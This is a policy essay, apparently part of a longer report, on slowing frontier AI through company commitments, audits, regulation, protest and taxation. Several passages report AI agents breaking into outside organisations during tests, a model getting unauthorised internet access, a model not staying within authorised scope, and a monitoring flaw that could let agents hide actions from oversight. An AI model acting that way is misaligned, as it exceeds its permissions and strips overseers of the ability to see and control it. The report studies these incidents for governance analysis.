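In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops this commitment. Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

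An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.

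This is the same logic as in the two-company example, where A pauses for as long as its lead allows. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about unreleased models that its rivals keep secret. A model counts as highly capable only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The commitment could therefore go unused for a long time, then lapse soon after Anthropic had to act on it.

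The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they accept its argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

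I think the main loss is the warning to governments. A leading company that stopped work and publicly explained why would alarm them much more than one that published a report describing high risks and carried on.

 

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and it largely judges its own progress on those goals. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early, based on its own comparison with the results of its bug bounties. A Risk Report must have outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

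### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection, and sent the companies questionnaires, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the Institute averaged their grades.

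| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The ranking is more informative than the exact scores. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Companies that publish more also give graders more to reward. The evidence predates the break-ins and pauses of that summer. A good grade also doesn't mean that a company is slowing anything down; Anthropic came first a few months after it dropped its pause commitment.

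### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then held back some work, according to company announcements and press reports.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack |
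| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | The three breaches |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A research model got limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Beyond its planned October date | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
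| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The length of OpenAI's September pause is unclear. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, while other reports say 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, so it lasted at least six days. During the pause, the company cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents look for ways out.

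OpenAI decided when to pause frontier AI training, what to fix and when to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

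OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint because the company gave up a finished product. Hale (2026) reported the withdrawal on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases. But customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so the withdrawal held back only the new model's improvements.

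Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain as damage control, because Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. According to Mathur, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says that Anthropic is delaying the model's release, whereas the other two reports say that it is delaying early training. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

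Anthropic's six-week delay equals half its lead if it is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when doing so risked disappointing new investors. A company can therefore do more than it has promised, at least for a few weeks. All of these pauses were much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones on cyber skills. A pause in training also doesn't necessarily delay a release by the same amount, because staff and chips can do other work during the pause.

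### Amodei's proposal and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier" by admitting outside evaluators, coordinating the speed of development and seeking cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent directors review the results. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It also does not limit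 training or set a threshold at which a company must stop.

By early December the main result was a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. It is too early to say whether the companies have kept the Accord, but the deadlines make a failure easy to notice.

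In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. On 30 November he called for a law based on five principles, which Mathur lists: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Amodei's own company would have to obey such a law, but so would its competitors, so holding back would put it at much less of a disadvantage.

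### Can a company's structure keep it honest?

Suleyman's plan also relies on new forms of company ownership. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. This legal form protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, and they are often the people who would lose money from a delay.

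Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of its board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Under the 2026 policy, the trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway. This is a real check, but the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy itself, and this structure didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment.

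OpenAI's history is less encouraging. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days it had to reinstate him because most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its employees. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board now oversees safety decisions, though the AI Safety Index still urges OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers.

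### From disclosure to liability

Disclosure is the mildest legal requirement, and several governments now impose it on the largest developers.

| Law | Main requirements | From when | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Documentation, plus risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports for the most powerful models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
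| California's SB 53 | Published safety policy, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety policy, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law can also penalise a company for breaking its own published policy, which turns a promise into a legal duty. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, so it can keep its more ambitious goals in a voluntary one.

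Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test an AI model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

An outside audit checks whether a company's account is true. California's SB 53 makes companies disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have rewarded companies for accepting an audit, but also encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405, also Californian,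 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have received complaints about them.

A licence goes further, because a company can't proceed without outside approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could introduce licensing in stages. Companies would first notify it of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Regulators could also require approval before release. A company that refused to comply would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

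Belfield would apply these rules only to training runs above a compute threshold, so they would cover five to ten companies that each do one or two such runs a year. The threshold would need regular revision because, as methods improve, developers could train equally capable models below it without permission.

Liability makes a company pay after the damage is done. It needs no inspectors and leaves the company to decide which precautions are worthwhile. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. In the United States, a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

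Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion shortly after its stock market debut, so even if a court took the whole company, its value would cover only 13 per cent of the $10 trillion loss from a disaster that killed a million people. A company run only for its shareholders would ignore the rest of the loss. Compulsory insurance of the kind Esvelt proposes for dangerous biology would help, but only up to the amount insurers can pay.

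### What makes an audit worth having?

An auditor needs expertise, access and independence, and few people have all three. The people who understand frontier models best often work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for the outside reviews it wants. It would still choose its own reviewers, though it plans to pick ones whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on working with companies like itself.

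In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the White House Accord's treatment of auditors a giant loophole and asks who will audit them. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but there is precedent for the worry. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. An auditor chosen by a regulator and paid from a common fund would have less to lose by reporting bad news.

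Auditors' access to internal systems matters because the most serious problems may be inside the company. METR and Redwood Research could find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring only because OpenAI let them examine its internal systems. An auditor who sees only the public product would also miss a dangerous model that the company uses for its own research.

The penalty for failing an audit has to be large enough to deter companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in the amount of New York's $3 million fine in about half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, and an order to withdraw a model might harm it even more.

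### Capture, incumbents and relocation

Regulators can become too close to the companies they regulate. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The gap in expertise and pay between regulators and companies would be at least as large in AI. Publishing regulators' decisions and banning staff from moving straight to a company they regulated would reduce the danger but not remove it.

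Some critics also think the leading companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned them against using safety concerns to lobby for a protective "moat". Rules that apply only to the largest training runs don't burden most start-ups, but they could discourage a new company from growing past the threshold. The leading companies may also help write standards that suit their own methods.

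But less competition might mean less racing. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, and Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. A government might therefore have to accept more market power in return for a slower race. It could limit the harm to customers by regulating prices or access, but that would require another capable regulator.

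The objection that companies will relocate is weaker against laws that apply wherever a product is offered. The EU's rules cover any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever its office is, so moving to Dubai would not exempt it. The company could instead refuse to serve European customers. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Rules on training are easier to escape because a company can train a model in another country, although it would need to take tens of thousands of controlled chips with it.

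### Slower, or only safer?

Disclosure and audits add little delay by themselves. A company can write its reports while it trains the next model, and an auditor can examine a system that is already on sale. Disclosure and audits slow a technology mainly when they uncover something that leads a company, regulator or customer to stop.

A licensing requirement can directly cause delay, and the length depends on which step needs approval. If a regulator takes two months to review each finished model, every model reaches the public two months late, but the company can work on the next one during the review. If the company needs approval before training each generation, the two-month delays may add up to six months after three generations.

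China has shown that a country can require approval for AI services and still spread AI quickly. Since August 2023, it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before they launch. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after receiving approval. By early 2025, however, China had registered more than 300 services, and its developers were publishing some of the world's best open models. The assessments focus heavily on political content, so they provide little evidence of how a regulator would treat a model that could design a weapon.

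A licence in one country also achieves little once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, though the developer might take longer to build it without the licensed model to learn from. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) concludes that light regulation would stop neither corporate racing nor proliferation, and calls for an international system that can halt development.

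Security rules are a partial exception, because a strict requirement to protect weights could slow proliferation without slowing ordinary use. Auditors can test compliance by trying to steal the weights.

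## What can public pressure change?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks embarrassment, so it is more likely to keep the promise when customers, employees and voters are paying attention. The public can also push governments to adopt binding rules, which is why Suleyman's plan includes popular movements.

Citizens and employees can slow a technology in at least six ways. They can vote against it. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. They can refuse to buy the product, or persuade a local authority to refuse a permit. They can also sue. In 1984 the activist Jeremy Rifkin won a court order against the first planned outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria, which were meant to protect crops from frost, and the test didn't take place until 1987. Employees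 can refuse to work on a project, which is most effective when their skills are scarce. Campaigners can shame a company or politician who cares about their reputation.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York for this "freeze" in June 1982, and that November voters supported it in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and neither superpower adopted the freeze. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

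The movement may still have changed Reagan's policy. Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the movement helped push the Reagan administration into talks on long-range weapons, which opened in the same month as the New York rally. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with much more, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Knopf's claim is easier to believe, because by 1987 the movement had shrunk and the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal.

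### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. Greenpeace and other groups demanded labels, and many wanted GM food and crops kept out. By 1999 most big British supermarkets had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products. That June, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg said they would hold up new approvals until the EU tightened its rules, and together they had enough votes to do it. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, a period usually called the de facto moratorium.

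It affected farming long after it ended. For the next two decades, European farmers grew only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed, which shoppers rarely noticed because meat from animals fed on it needed no label. Worldwide, farmers planted under 2 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019.

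Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), give activists much of the credit for keeping GM crops out of Europe, but they emphasise that a few supermarket chains sold most of the food. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins (2003) write that public opposition split the industry, as retailers afraid of losing customers stopped supporting the biotechnology companies. Neither study can show what would have happened without the mad cow scandal.

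### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power wanted governments to cancel planned reactors and eventually close existing ones. In 1975 they occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built the reactor. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham reactor at a cost of more than $5 billion, but Suffolk County refused to take part in the evacuation planning that the reactor's licence required. Shoreham never entered commercial operation. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023.

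Herbert Kitschelt (1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. American and German opponents could use courts and licensing hearings to delay construction. French opponents had few such options, and France kept building reactors.

Protest was only one reason American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than forecast, interest rates were high, and regulators tightened safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) gives more weight to the choices of officials and utilities than to protest.

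Campaigners had most success when they could point to a particular site or product and a few authorities could block it, such as five governments or one county. Substitutes also helped, since shoppers could buy food made with ordinary soya and utilities could burn coal or gas. The nuclear freeze probably had more public support than either of the other causes, but it needed the agreement of two superpowers, and local governments had no permitting power over warheads.

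### How much does protest change?

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, so simply comparing places with large and small protests exaggerates their effect. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) used the weather to avoid this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States, and fewer people came where it rained. By comparing rainy places with otherwise similar dry ones, they estimated that each additional protester brought the Republicans 7 to 14 more votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from places with bigger rallies also voted more conservatively.

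Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties close to nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Using differences in rainfall, he estimated that violent protests in April 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans that year.

Studies like these assume that rain changes votes only by keeping protesters at home. Jonathan Mellon has found nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, some of which could also affect votes. Even when a shift of a few percentage points decides an election, it may not determine what happens to a technology afterwards.

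In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), Marco Giugni tracked environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. He found that protest had little effect on policy by itself and mattered more when public opinion and powerful politicians were already on its side.

Activists often cite Erica Chenoweth's finding that governments almost never survive a campaign in which 3.5 per cent of the population takes part, which would mean about 12 million Americans. Her cases are attempts to overthrow a government or expel an occupier, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people it would take to win a limit on AI training.

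### AI employees and open letters

In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire in 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

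A refusal by one company's staff is easier to get round than a refusal across the industry. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter in which staff of the two rivals ask for limits on military AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The employees accuse officials of trying to divide the companies, and write, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The two racing companies in the earlier example had the same problem, since each needed to know whether the other was holding back.

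Open letters from the wider public have made larger demands with less success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed, and no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. No government has adopted the ban.

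Employees of AI companies made a milder request in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*), and 1,324 by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

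OpenAI endorsed the open letter from frontier lab employees. Its statement, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for slower progress "at some point in the future". The letter did not require signatories to stop working, and it set no date or threshold for a slowdown.

The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's disclosure, a week earlier, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack shook Altman, who later said the industry might have to pace development while society prepared. The letter may have helped make it respectable for chief executives to call for pacing that September, but the White House Accord they then signed put no limit on training.

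A narrower request may be easier to win. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes staff asking for protection if they speak publicly about risks, and California's SB 53 later gave some of them legal protection. Such protection doesn't slow AI directly, but it makes outsiders more likely to learn of a reason to slow down.

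Consumers have had less effect on AI companies than employees have. Brayden King's research on boycotts suggests that companies concede more often when a boycott gets heavy press coverage and their sales or reputation are already declining. Leading AI companies, by contrast, have been growing quickly. A customer who quits one chatbot can also switch to a competitor's, which takes revenue from one developer without slowing the industry.

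### Data centres

Data centres are visible and need land, electricity and local permission. American opponents mostly object to their effect on electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled in one quarter, and Fortune (2026) gives the new total as 833. Over one weekend in July 2026, people held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

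Three trackers count the data center projects that opponents have stopped. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also counts projects that are only delayed. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and the firm Relae count only cancellations. Relae's figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The figure for 2025 comes from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*.

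| Period | Tracker | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | not given | about $156 billion blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | at least 75 | about $130 billion blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion cancelled |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | not given | about $130 billion cancelled |

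Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the exact sums deserve little weight. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. Other problems make the totals too high. Exponent (2025) points out that local groups hadn't opposed several of the large projects in an earlier Data Center Watch report, and that some developers had withdrawn a proposal only to submit a similar one nearby.

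Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. A council can therefore stop a data centre, as Suffolk County stopped the Shoreham nuclear plant, and it can do so before anyone has spent billions of dollars on construction.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided with opponents of data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent voted to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

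States have begun to act too. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI Data Center Backlash Goes Local* (2026) reports that New York's governor in July paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have bans or moratoriums.

These limits mostly don't affect projects that developers have already started. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects existing approvals and that some of the new limits last only 180 days. Owners of approved sites may even gain, because they will face less new competition.

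### Has opposition slowed construction?

Satellite images are a better guide to construction than lists of cancelled plans. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that American developers began building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, down 28 per cent from the previous quarter's record. But they started another 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Three campuses accounted for more than a third of October's total, so a few start dates can change a quarterly figure substantially. Some developers may also have rushed to start before the elections.

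Opposition is only one possible cause of the dip. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites a February estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 could arrive late, for reasons that also include power shortages and permit problems.

The effect could grow. Governors or governors-elect in nine states have promised or imposed a pause, and Cleanview says those states hold 41 per cent of planned American capacity. But 58 gigawatts are already under construction, compared with 65 now operating, so compute will keep growing for some time whatever the governors do.

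If opposition eventually leaves American developers with a quarter less compute than they would otherwise have had, and their compute still doubles every year, the delay formula with *g* = 3 gives ln 1.33 / ln 6 years, or about two months. Companies could shorten this delay by building abroad. They could also take the compute from customers instead of research, in which case the frontier would hardly slow.

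The aims of data centre opponents also limit how much their pressure can slow AI. A House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Such a law would address the complaint about electricity bills, and a company that can afford the upgrades could then build with less opposition. That would do very little for people who want to slow AI because they fear the models.

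### Wide support, weakly held

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too quickly". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) describes a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports that a third of Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, but half say AI is good for them personally.

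Few people seem to vote on AI. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in November, at 1 per cent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Both findings could be right, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. Reagan's landslide in 1984 shows how little a popular cause can matter when voters choose a president.

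Weakly held opinions still count when people vote on a single question. A resident of Trenton who cared most about grocery prices could vote against data centres without giving up anything else. Politicians may also respond before an election. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, told a post-election webinar that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, though Mamo hadn't seen their private polling.

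But opinion can move quickly in either direction. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of Americans now oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they were roughly evenly split. A campaign that depends on this opposition has reason to seek binding rules while it lasts.

### Does pressure hand the lead to closed societies?

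President Trump argues that slowing AI would let China gain an advantage, and protest does put more pressure on some rival countries than on others. When a few Muscovites formed an independent peace group in 1982, the Soviet authorities harassed and arrested its members. That same year, a million people marched freely in New York. AI developers in Beijing are similarly shielded from public pressure, since they have no reason to fear a hostile referendum.

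The Chinese public does have some power, though. In 2016 thousands of people in Lianyungang protested against a plan to build a nuclear reprocessing plant there, and the city suspended it. The plant would have had a visible local site, like most of the projects that Western movements have stopped. Nobody has shown that Chinese citizens could force a change in national AI policy.

A two-month delay would also use up only part of the American lead, which has averaged about seven months. The danger of losing that lead is greater if many states impose long pauses. Campaigners can reduce it by asking for restraint on both sides, as Forsberg did, but a mutual limit is much harder to win than a zoning ban. The public seems willing to take some risk. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults consider it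 highly important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same of competing with China.

### Stopping the wrong things

Movements can also block useful applications while more dangerous work continues. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) calculated that delays to Golden Rice, a GM crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover reply that the rice wasn't ready for farmers anyway, because its yields were too low. Opposition to GM crops did not prevent a Dutch laboratory from modifying bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets.

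Local opposition to data centres is similarly indiscriminate. A council that refuses a permit can't tell whether the chips would have been used to train a model that finds software flaws or to read X-rays for a hospital. Noise or water use may be a good reason to refuse, but that doesn't make the refusal a good safety measure.

Campaigners can choose narrower targets. Google's employees objected to one military contract, and the 2025 statement concerns superintelligence, not existing medical and office software. But narrow targets are often hard to see. Protesters can gather outside a building site, but they may not learn about a dangerous training run until the company has finished it, and then only if an employee or auditor reveals it or a law requires the company to disclose it.

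## Could tax reform slow a technology?

A tax covers a whole industry at once and leaves each company to decide what to cut back. Opponents who want councils to refuse data centres, by contrast, have to fight over each site. A tax may also be easier to pass than other restraints. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that tax offices already exist, that companies know how to deal with them, and that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other major bills need more.

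People propose taxes on AI and automation for at least four reasons. Some want money to help people the technology harms, such as workers who lose their jobs. Some think the tax system rewards companies for replacing people with machines, and they want to remove that subsidy. Others want to tax developers for the expected cost of injuries their work might cause to strangers, which would give developers a reason to care about that risk. And some want to slow adoption to give everyone more time to adjust.

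Raising revenue and slowing AI can conflict. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI services and a government adds a 10 per cent tax. If they have no good alternative and cut their use by 2 per cent, the tax raises $9.8 billion but barely slows AI. If they can easily switch to something untaxed and cut their use by 90 per cent, the tax raises $1 billion.

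Suleyman wants governments to shift taxation from labour towards capital (machines, software, buildings and the income from owning them), partly through a tax on automation. His main reason seems to be to fund security and welfare while machines take over work. Taxes on labour raise about three-quarters of US federal revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), so a large fall in wages would leave the government short of money just when more people needed help.

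### A worker or a machine

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) provide the best-known evidence that the tax system favours machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, they estimated effective tax rates, which combine all the taxes and deductions that apply. In the United States, the rate on labour was 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017. About half of the decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let a company deduct the cost of a machine sooner. The most generous allowance, which lets a company deduct the whole cost at once, began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it in 2025.

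Suppose a firm can use either a worker who needs to take home $42,000 a year or a machine that costs $300,000 to do a job. The machine loses 14 per cent of its value each year, or $42,000, and the investors who paid for it want an annual return of 4 per cent after tax, or $12,000. Without taxes, the worker would cost $42,000 a year and the machine $54,000, so the firm would hire the worker. With a 30 per cent tax on labour, the firm has to spend $60,000 for the worker to take home the same amount. A 5 per cent tax on the investors' return raises the machine's annual cost to only about $54,600, so the firm buys the machine.

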